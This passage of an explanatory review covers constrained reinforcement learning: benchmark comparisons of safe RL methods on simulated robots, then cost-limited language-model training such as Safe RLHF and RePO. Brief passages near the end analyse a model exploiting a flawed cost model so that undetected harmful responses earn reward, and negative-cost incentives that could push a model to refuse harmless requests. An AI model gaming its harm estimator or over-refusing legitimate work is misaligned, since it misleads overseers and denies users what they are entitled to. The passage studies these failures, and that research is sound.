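Old episodes can replace some of the new ones, but the algorithm must weight each by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the policy that did. The weight is a product of one probability ratio per time step, so it can become very large. If every action has a probability of at least 0.1, the general bound for a 50-step episode allows weights of up to 10⁵⁰. Mestres and colleagues prove a tighter bound for episodes from policies with similar parameters. In their navigation experiment, old data helped only when they restricted the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2.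 Restricting the weights biases the estimates, but the safety theorem assumes unbiased ones.

### Navigation and cart-pole experiments

The first experiments used two simulated robots that had to reach a target among five obstacles. One could move in any direction and started with a hand-built safe policy. The other had to steer like a wheeled vehicle and started with random parameters, which usually gave an unsafe policy. The table shows the share of policies during training whose measured cost was within the limit, and the average return over the last 100 updates.

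| Method | Free-moving robot: feasible | Return | Steered robot: feasible | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 0 | 26.68% | −52.99 | 2.17% | −60.54 |
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 4 | 85.37% | −55.53 | 83.28% | −60.66 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.33 | 99.72% | −61.52 |
| Safe gradient flow | 99.96% | −39.95 | 99.83% | −48.01 |

Both CPO and safe gradient flow kept a larger share of policies feasible than either version of the primal-dual method, which supports the case for recalculating the multiplier at each update. CPO had a higher return than the primal-dual method only for the free-moving robot, and it had the lowest return of all for the steered robot. The difference in safety between CPO and safe gradient flow is small, about one policy per run over the free-moving robot's 1,500 updates. Mestres and colleagues replaced the Fisher matrix in CPO with the identity matrix,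 so the difference in return may not carry over to standard CPO.

The bound on the number of episodes was very conservative. With only 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of policies exceeded the limit, and with 400 none did.

A robot following a feasible policy in these tasks could still hit obstacles often. Each step inside an obstacle had a cost of nearly 1, and each step outside had a small negative cost, so time in open space could offset a collision. Mestres and colleagues' formula guarantees only that about half of all episodes avoid collisions for the free-moving robot, and it gives no guarantee for the steered robot, which has a larger offset.

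Mestres and colleagues later tested the data-reusing version on a similar navigation task and on a task where a cart must balance a pole without hitting a wall. All methods, including CPO, stayed within the limit on the cart task. Safe gradient flow earned more reward than CPO on both tasks.

The settings make the cart task a weak test of safety. With k = 0.1 and h at most 0.001, each update could use at most 0.01% of the margin if its estimates were exact. Over a run's 600 updates, that adds up to about 6% of the initial margin, so the policy could hardly have approached the limit. In the navigation task, k = 9 and h = 0.1 allowed each update to use up to 90% of the margin.

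### The sample cost of strict feasibility

A separate theoretical question is how much extra data an algorithm needs to return a policy with no violation at all, compared with one that may exceed the limit by ε. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answer it for finite problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. In both cases the reward must be within ε of the best. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the required numbers of episodes are

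- SAH³/ε² if the policy may exceed the limit by ε;
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all.

The Slater margin ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. The first number matches the known minimum for problems with no cost limit, so a limit that allows small violations adds essentially nothing to the data requirement. Requiring strict feasibility multiplies the data requirement by H²/ζ². For episodes of H = 100 steps, that is a factor of 100 if the safest policy's expected cost is 10 below the limit, and 10,000 if it is only 1 below.

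The factor comes from training with a tighter limit, d − Δ. Mixing a share Δ/ζ of the safest policy into the best feasible one meets the tighter limit and lowers the reward by at most HΔ/ζ. The largest Δ that keeps this bound within ε/2 is ζε/(2H). The algorithm then has to keep its excess cost below Δ instead of ε. Since the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, replacing ε with ζε/(2H) in the first formula gives the second, up to a constant.

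In general, no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ζ and ε. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) cites a 2022 lower bound with the same dependence. The lower bound holds even for an algorithm that can try any action in any state of a simulator. If costs are never negative and d = 0, then ζ = 0 and the strict bound is infinite.

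"Strict" here applies only to the policy the algorithm returns, a mixture of all the policies from training. Liu and colleagues bound the total violation over training, letting slack in some episodes cancel excess in others, so individual policies may break the limit. Choosing Δ also requires knowing ζ in advance.

These bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for robots with continuous positions and speeds. Tian and colleagues make the bound depend on the number of features instead, assuming that weighted sums of fixed features can represent the expected future reward and cost of every policy. The number of simulator queries their algorithm needs to return a strictly feasible policy grows as 1/ε³, so halving the error ε takes eight times as many queries. The algorithm again returns a mixture, and it needs a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has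 already visited.

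## What do benchmark comparisons show?

In tests on simulated robots, no method reliably achieves the highest reward while keeping cost below the limit. Which method looks safest depends on how researchers measure violations, whose code they run and where they set the limit.

### Measuring violations

Most papers report the final cost, which is the average cost of the policies at the end of training. This leaves out the costs earlier in training, which can differ greatly between runs with the same final cost. Two invented runs of ten updates each, with a limit of 25, illustrate this. In run A, the policies have expected costs of 100 and 60, then 5 for seven updates, and finally 25. In run B, the expected cost is 30 for nine updates and then 25.

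| Measure | Run A | Run B | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 25 | 25 | tie |
| Cost regret | 110 | 45 | B |
| Share of policies over the limit | 20% | 90% | A |
| Average cost over training | 22 | 29.5 | A |

Cost regret adds up the amounts by which policies exceed the limit, so run A's two very unsafe policies account for most of it. The share of policies over the limit ignores the size of each violation, so a cost of 30 counts the same as a cost of 100. In the average over training, run A's seven low-cost updates help offset its high-cost ones.

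Ray and colleagues recommend an average called the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of time steps. They argue that a measure of safety should count every collision, because a collision does harm whether or not the policy is over its limit at the time. They concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the steady run is clearly preferable.

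All four measures ignore how costs are spread across an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs. The agent spends up to eight consecutive steps in a forbidden zone on one path and at most three on the other. To calculate their measure, they divide the longest run of consecutive costly steps in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest value in each batch and average these values over training. They argue that long violations do more harm, and that brief ones teach the agent more about where the boundary lies. The first argument fits an overheating motor better than a collision, where a single step can do all the damage.

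### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo), three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The layout changes with every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. The agent receives a cost of 1 for each time step in which the robot touches or enters something it should avoid. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the usual cost limit of 25 per episode allows an unsafe interaction in 2.5% of steps on average.

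Safety Gym relied on a software library that lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor with more robots, camera input and tasks in which a running robot must obey a speed limit. Most of the recent experiments described in earlier sections used this suite.

In tests by Ji and colleagues, the ranking of methods depends on the measure. During training, PID control of the multiplier λ reached strongly unsafe costs less often than PPO-Lagrangian. But PID control exceeded the cost limit in 11 of the 20 navigation tasks for which they list evaluation results, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in 6.

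### CPO's poor result in 2019

CPO, the trust-region method that predicts the cost of each new policy, performed poorly in the first large comparison on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues tested it against PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost, and against Lagrangian versions of both. They used a cost limit of 25 and trained each method three times per task, with different random seeds. Training lasted 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo.

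The table gives averages over the 18 tasks at the end of training, as multiples of PPO's result. The excess is how much the final cost exceeds the limit.

| Method | Reward | Excess | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit on nearly every task, while the Lagrangian methods roughly met it. Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the 2017 experiments of Achiam and colleagues, in which CPO generally kept to its limits better than a primal-dual method. They attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones.

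The benchmark experiments did not test this explanation. They also left out cost shaping, which adds an extra cost for predicted danger. Without it, CPO had narrowly missed the limit even on the older tasks.

The Lagrangian methods were safer than PPO but earned much less reward. With Doggo, TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian earned almost none, although PPO learned to walk easily. CPO, also with Doggo, earned about half of PPO's reward and exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

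Results also depend on the implementation. Ji and colleagues ran several algorithms in more than one implementation, including the code that accompanied the 2019 study. On PointGoal1, where a point robot has to reach goals among hazards, CPO's cost was 1.99 times the limit with the 2019 code, and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.77 times. In Ji and colleagues' own library, CPO's cost was 1.10 times the limit and PPO-Lagrangian's was 1.50 times. Which method is safer on this task therefore depends on the library, so the 2019 result is weak evidence that CPO is inherently worse.

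### Ten algorithms on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO, their trust-region method with a built-in barrier, to nine other algorithms on four running tasks and four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five seeds per task. Two of the nine, FOCOPS and CUP, first compute an ideal next policy and then train the network to match it.

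C-TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and P3O (the penalty method that C3PO builds on) were among the algorithms that finished within the cost limit overall, but CPO and CUP did not. Among the safe methods, P3O had the least cost regret, and TRPO-Lagrangian had notably more than the others because its cost swung above and below the limit during training.

The differences are large in RacecarCircle, where a car earns reward for driving in a circle but has to stay within a boundary. The limit on expected cost is 25.

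| Method | Final cost | Cost regret | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 13.1 | 1,368 | 0.9 |
| C-TRPO | 21.7 | 1,466 | 30.3 |
| CPO | 23.1 | 2,247 | 29.8 |
| PID control | 33.3 | 2,574 | 8.1 |
| PCPO | 15.8 | 4,060 | 6.9 |
| CUP | 21.6 | 4,775 | 27.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 20.6 | 4,890 | 34.6 |
| IPO | 24.6 | 5,927 | 1.5 |
| FOCOPS | 21.4 | 6,032 | 24.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 31.7 | 6,322 | 30.9 |

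An engineer who trains in a simulator and deploys only the final policy would choose TRPO-Lagrangian here, since it earned the most reward and finished within the limit. For training on a real car, C-TRPO would be better because it had less than a third of TRPO-Lagrangian's regret and earned only slightly less reward.

P3O was safe in this task but earned only 3% of C-TRPO's reward. In PointGoal it earned 5.7, compared with 20.9 for C-TRPO. Milosevic and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the wide margin that P3O keeps below the limit. But the loss depends heavily on the task, since P3O earned between 98% and 107% of C-TRPO's reward in the four running tasks.

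"Within the limit overall" refers to an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the 40 runs and so can exclude as many as ten very unsafe runs, the equivalent of two whole tasks. C-TRPO's final cost exceeded the limit in three of the eight tasks: 27.1 in PointPush, 29.6 in PointGoal and 36.8 in CarButton. Only PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in CarButton, and neither earned positive reward there. P3O finished CarButton with a cost of 40.9 and almost twice C-TRPO's regret.

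CPO did much better than in 2019. Its highest final cost in any of the eight tasks was 33.5.

### Tracing the whole trade-off

Both comparisons used a single cost limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much reward is available at each level of cost. The March 2026 version reports 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each, on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with ten seeds.

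Of these runs, 2,000 trained PPO with a fixed multiplier λ, set to one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. Plotting the average reward against the average cost for each λ gives a curve for every task. The curve's slope indicates how much reward the agent loses when the designer tightens the limit a little.

The curves differ a lot between tasks. In PointCircle, reward rises steeply with cost up to about 20 and only a little after that. In PointButton, the slope is roughly constant. For Hopper, a one-legged running robot, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A method that settles slightly below its limit therefore loses a lot of reward at some limits and hardly any at others, so the choice of limit can change its rank.

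The other 480 runs used two cost limits per task and compared three ways of setting λ: the best fixed value from the first experiment, plain gradient updates, and PID updates. Spoor and colleagues count a method as best if it earns the most reward among those whose average cost is within the limit. Gradient updates were best in three of the four navigation tasks at a limit of 10, and PID updates were best in three of the four at a limit of 25. Over all 16 combinations of task and limit, gradient updates were best in seven, PID updates in six and the fixed value in two. In the remaining combination, PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, no method met the limit.

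| PointGoal1 | Cost at limit 10 | Reward | Cost at limit 25 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed λ | 8.49 | 5.80 | 25.48 | 23.80 |
| Gradient updates | 9.06 | 6.62 | 25.52 | 22.83 |
| PID updates | 27.47 | 22.34 | 30.84 | 24.73 |

With a cost limit of 10, PID updates earned more than three times as much reward as gradient updates, but only because their cost rose to almost three times the limit.

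These runs are poor evidence against PID control because the controller had hardly any of the features that damp oscillation. It had no derivative term, and its proportional gain was 0.0001, so an excess cost of 17.5 raised λ by less than 0.002. Its integral gain was also 0.0001, while the gradient updates used a step size of 0.035.

The violation may have occurred because λ moved too slowly. λ started at 1. If it was updated once per training epoch of 20,000 steps, exceeding the limit by 17.5 throughout training would have raised it to only about 4, below the best fixed value of 4.67 for a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues note that they tried only one PID setting and that a broader search would give a better picture of the method.

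Gradient updates kept to the cost limit fairly well in this study. Their average cost exceeded it in four of the 16 combinations, and by at most 11%.

### Safe averages and unsafe runs

Many training runs can end over the cost limit even when the average cost is within it. With gradient updates on PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, the average cost was 9.06 and the standard deviation across seeds was 2.46. If the costs follow a normal distribution, about 35% of runs would end over the limit.

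The result for a fixed λ on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, is more extreme. With a cost limit of 400, the average cost was 284 and the standard deviation was 428. Seven runs with a cost of 20 and three with a cost of 900 would give almost exactly these figures. The average would then be well within the limit, even though three of the ten runs had more than twice the allowed cost. A fixed λ produces the same kind of split in the two-action example.

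Spoor and colleagues warn that methods that keep the average cost within the limit can still produce individual runs that exceed it. They ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

Too few seeds can also make a ranking unreliable. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much faster simulator and used it to train every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score. It shrank to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five, and further seeds helped little. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to have similar scores, so three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did. Three seeds per task, as in the 2019 study, are therefore too few to rank methods on a single task, although an average over 18 tasks is more reliable.

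Some researchers now report results seed by seed. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests PPO-Lagrangian in a driving simulator against a version that also uses signals from a vision-language model. In the hardest setting, the new version had a smaller share of episodes over the limit on eight of ten seeds. In the easiest setting, PPO-Lagrangian did better on all three seeds. According to the paper, costs during training and in the final test may rank methods differently, because the agent trains with randomised actions and traffic, while the test fixes both.

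### Tuning and the home advantage

Tomilin and colleagues also compared seven constrained methods on 24 versions of their tasks, across three levels of difficulty. They trained for 500 million steps with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of the versions but earned the most reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O earned the most reward in eight but met the limit in only 71%. PID control met the limit in 79% and earned the most reward in one.

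These ranks depend on settings unrelated to safety. On a task where a point robot pushes a block, lowering PPO's clipping ratio from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved all three from behind FOCOPS to ahead of it.

Researchers who propose a method usually know its settings best, which can bias a comparison in its favour. For example, Milosevic and colleagues chose C-TRPO's barrier function because it performed best in their experiments. Ray and colleagues were not promoting a new algorithm, but they tuned the settings by hand and caution that their results don't represent the best each algorithm could do.

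*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a systematic search for good settings only for the rival Lagrangian method, then runs every method with 30 seeds. If the new method still performs better, better tuning is unlikely to be the reason.

### From simulation to real robots

All of these comparisons used simulations. Ray and colleagues say that the Safety Gym tasks are inspired by practical robotics problems but don't simulate them exactly. Ji and colleagues warn that results from their suite may not carry over to complex real-world applications.

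The usual limit allows an unsafe interaction in 2.5% of steps, which is also lenient by real-world standards. Repeating the experiments on hardware would be slow, because a single run of 10 million steps at ten decisions per second would take more than 11 days of continuous operation.

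## Does the problem also arise when language models are trained under a cost limit?

Researchers have seen several of the same failures in language models, including violations during training and unstable multipliers, but mostly in small or deliberately difficult tests. Language models also add a source of error, because a second neural network usually has to estimate the harm in a piece of text, whereas a robot simulator records every collision exactly.

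### From human feedback to a cost limit

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It is therefore a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. An episode usually consists of one prompt and one response. (Training algorithms often split the response into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and treat each token as an action.)

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and researchers train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

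1/(1 + exp(R_B − R_A)),

where R_A and R_B are the reward model's scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model keeps it from changing so much that the scores become unreliable.

A cost model, trained in a similar way, can score harm. If J_R is the average helpfulness score and J_C is the average harm score, the task is again to maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

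### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to train a language model this way. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

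The cost model was trained on both the rankings and the safety labels. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so the labels are needed to set the zero point. Harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with d = 0 in the first round of training and d = −3 in the next two. Because these costs can be negative, a limit of zero is much less strict here than for a robot whose costs are never negative.

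Training used a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where α is a step size and J_C is a moving average of recent costs. This keeps λ positive without a floor. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ²(J_C − d), so it reacts 100 times more slowly to a violation at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1. A long feasible period could therefore leave the method slow to respond to a new violation. At the beginning of each round, λ was 0.5 or 1, so the penalty on harm applied from the first update.

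### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. In each round they collected new responses and judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. In pairwise comparisons by human evaluators, the final model's Elo rating, which is calculated from those comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Differences of that size correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B. These gains reflect the new data as well as the cost limit.

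A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with training that used one of seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the responses. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) repeats the warning about the scalarization fallacy for language models. But the KL penalty works like the entropy bonus in the two-action example, so in theory a suitable fixed weight exists. Finding it is difficult, and Dai and colleagues tried no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

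### Harmful responses behind a safe average

A limit on average harm lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. A response with a cost of −10 can also offset two with a cost of 5, so two thirds of all responses could be harmful and the limit would still be met.

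Peng and colleagues found a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. In training runs on this and two other sets of prompts, Safe RLHF still left about a third of the responses in each batch harmful.

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each response's cost C with max(0, C). The two responses above then count as 0 and 5, and the average is zero only if every response is harmless. In practice, the algorithm optimises harmless responses only for helpfulness and penalises cost only in harmful ones, so there is no training benefit from making a harmless response even safer.

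The penalty weight λ rises by a multiple of the average rectified cost, up to a cap, and never falls. It therefore can't oscillate, but if it grows too large, it stays too large. No policy can have a rectified cost below zero, so the Slater condition fails and λ isn't a true Lagrange multiplier.

The table shows results for two starting models. SACPO, the method from *Stepwise Alignment*, trains the model directly on human comparisons, first for helpfulness and then for safety. All columns except the last come from the reward and cost models. For the last column, GPT-4 judged responses to a different and mostly harder set of prompts.

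| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Harmless responses | Harmless according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
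| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

RePO didn't reduce helpfulness relative to either starting model. SACPO gained much more helpfulness than RePO only on Llama 3.2-3B, where SACPO's average cost was over the limit.

Peng and colleagues attribute RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF to the rectified cost, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. On Llama 3.2-3B, the policy's learning rate was 2.5 times as high with RePO as with Safe RLHF. On Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a model that Dai and colleagues had trained and published.

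### Oscillation and overshoot

Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier for their first round but don't measure oscillation. The average cost in the table, −12.50, is also far below that round's limit of zero, so it is weak evidence about how steadily Safe RLHF can hold a model at its limit.

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) observed that the standard primal-dual method oscillated and failed to converge with both step sizes at 0.6. Their problem matches the two-action example except that it adds a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. The penalty damps the cycle, but large steps can outweigh the damping. If both updates use the current policy and multiplier, a calculation near the solution shows that the policy would have settled with a multiplier step size below about 0.24.

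They then trained Alpaca-7B with settings chosen to make the standard method unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times as high. The standard method produced a less safe model than their optimistic version did. This suggests that instability can affect a model with billions of parameters, but not that it is common at ordinary settings.

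The optimistic version replaces the latest excess cost e_t in the multiplier update with 2e_t − e_{t−1}. The extra differences e_t − e_{t−1} add up to the latest excess, so the change amounts to adding the proportional term of PID control to ln λ. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the best feasible policy. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of that policy, whose size depends on the estimation errors.

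*LACONIC* (2026), which limits response length instead of harm, reports an overshoot in the other direction. In one version, the cost was the number of tokens over the budget, divided by the budget, so responses under the budget had negative costs. Whenever λ was positive, the model was rewarded for shortening every response, including those already within the budget. In a test with a small mathematics model, the average response shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8%, although performance later recovered. Harm scores that can go below zero create a similar incentive, which could lead a model to refuse harmless requests.

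### Crossing the limit during training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report the most direct evidence of violations during training. In an artificial CMDP and a language-model task, a primal-dual method repeatedly exceeded the cost limit. Their method, which uses a logarithmic barrier, stayed within the limit throughout but ended further from the best possible reward.

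They argue that such violations matter because developers may evaluate, inspect or deploy a model from the middle of a run. Their method also estimates gradients by slightly changing the model's parameters and asking people to judge the resulting responses, so these altered models must be safe too. The method uses cautious estimates of the margin below the limit and shortens any step that might cross it.

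The guarantee requires a lot of data. According to the leading terms of the bound, halving the error takes 64 times as many responses and 256 times as many human judgments. Another term grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, and for a model with billions of parameters, it dominates at any realistic level of error.

### Starting over the limit

Chen and colleagues' guarantee also requires a starting model that is within the limit by some margin. Both starting models in the table were over the limit, so neither meets this requirement.

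Safe RLHF and RePO brought both models below the limit. A language model may recover more easily than many robots because it can refuse to answer, much as a robot with a torque limit can stand still. Alpaca-7B also gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompts, so the algorithm had examples of each. However, SACPO left Llama 3.2-3B over the limit, and the driving model described earlier never reached its target.

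Other failures seen in control tasks are expected in language models, but these language-model studies don't report them. A model that almost never refused would give the algorithm few harmless responses to learn from, as in the two-action example at p = 0.999. A model could also, in principle, get stuck at a harmful local minimum. None of the studies measures how long recovery takes. They also don't use CPO, so they provide no evidence about its prediction errors.

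### When the cost model is wrong

A language model can satisfy the limit on estimated harm and still break the limit its designer intended. Suppose half of a model's responses are harmful and the cost model misses a fifth of these. If training replaces every response that the cost model flags with a harmless one, the estimated share of harmful responses falls to zero while 10% of responses are still harmful. Training could also push the true share above 10%, because undetected harmful responses can earn reward without penalty. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly.

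Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in harmless responses. It scored a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe because, they argue, the refusal called the method "dangerous and unethical".

They also argue that rankings can outweigh the safety labels, because five responses have only five labels but produce ten pairwise comparisons. The published Safe RLHF formula doesn't support this explanation, because it counts both responses' labels in every comparison, so their weight grows as fast as that of the rankings.

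Their replacement classifier, trained only on safety labels, agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. It treats any information that could assist harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, so it may be stricter than another designer would want. They combine the classifier with a fixed penalty on the average excess, which still lets safe responses offset harmful ones.

A different approach is to test the trained model before release. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a model with a stricter limit, then measure its average cost on held-out prompts. They accept the model only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is within the limit. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 90% confidence, the measured average would have to be at least about 0.2 below the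 limit.

Their method met all five cost limits tested, with one run at each, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. In a separate test with a limit of zero, none of 30 runs produced an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the highest the method allows, 30 runs would all be safe only about 4% of the time.

The test accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings without safety labels, so a score of zero need not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. They also assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but safety can vary greatly between sets of prompts. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 judged 94% of responses from Alpaca-7B trained with RePO to be safe on prompts from the dataset used in training, but only 49% on a separate set about physical safety.

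Some newer methods avoid a learned cost model by using human judgments directly in each update. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two such methods, and the barrier method of Chen and colleagues is another. These methods still depend on consistent judgments, but the crowdworkers for Safe RLHF disagreed about safety a third of the time.
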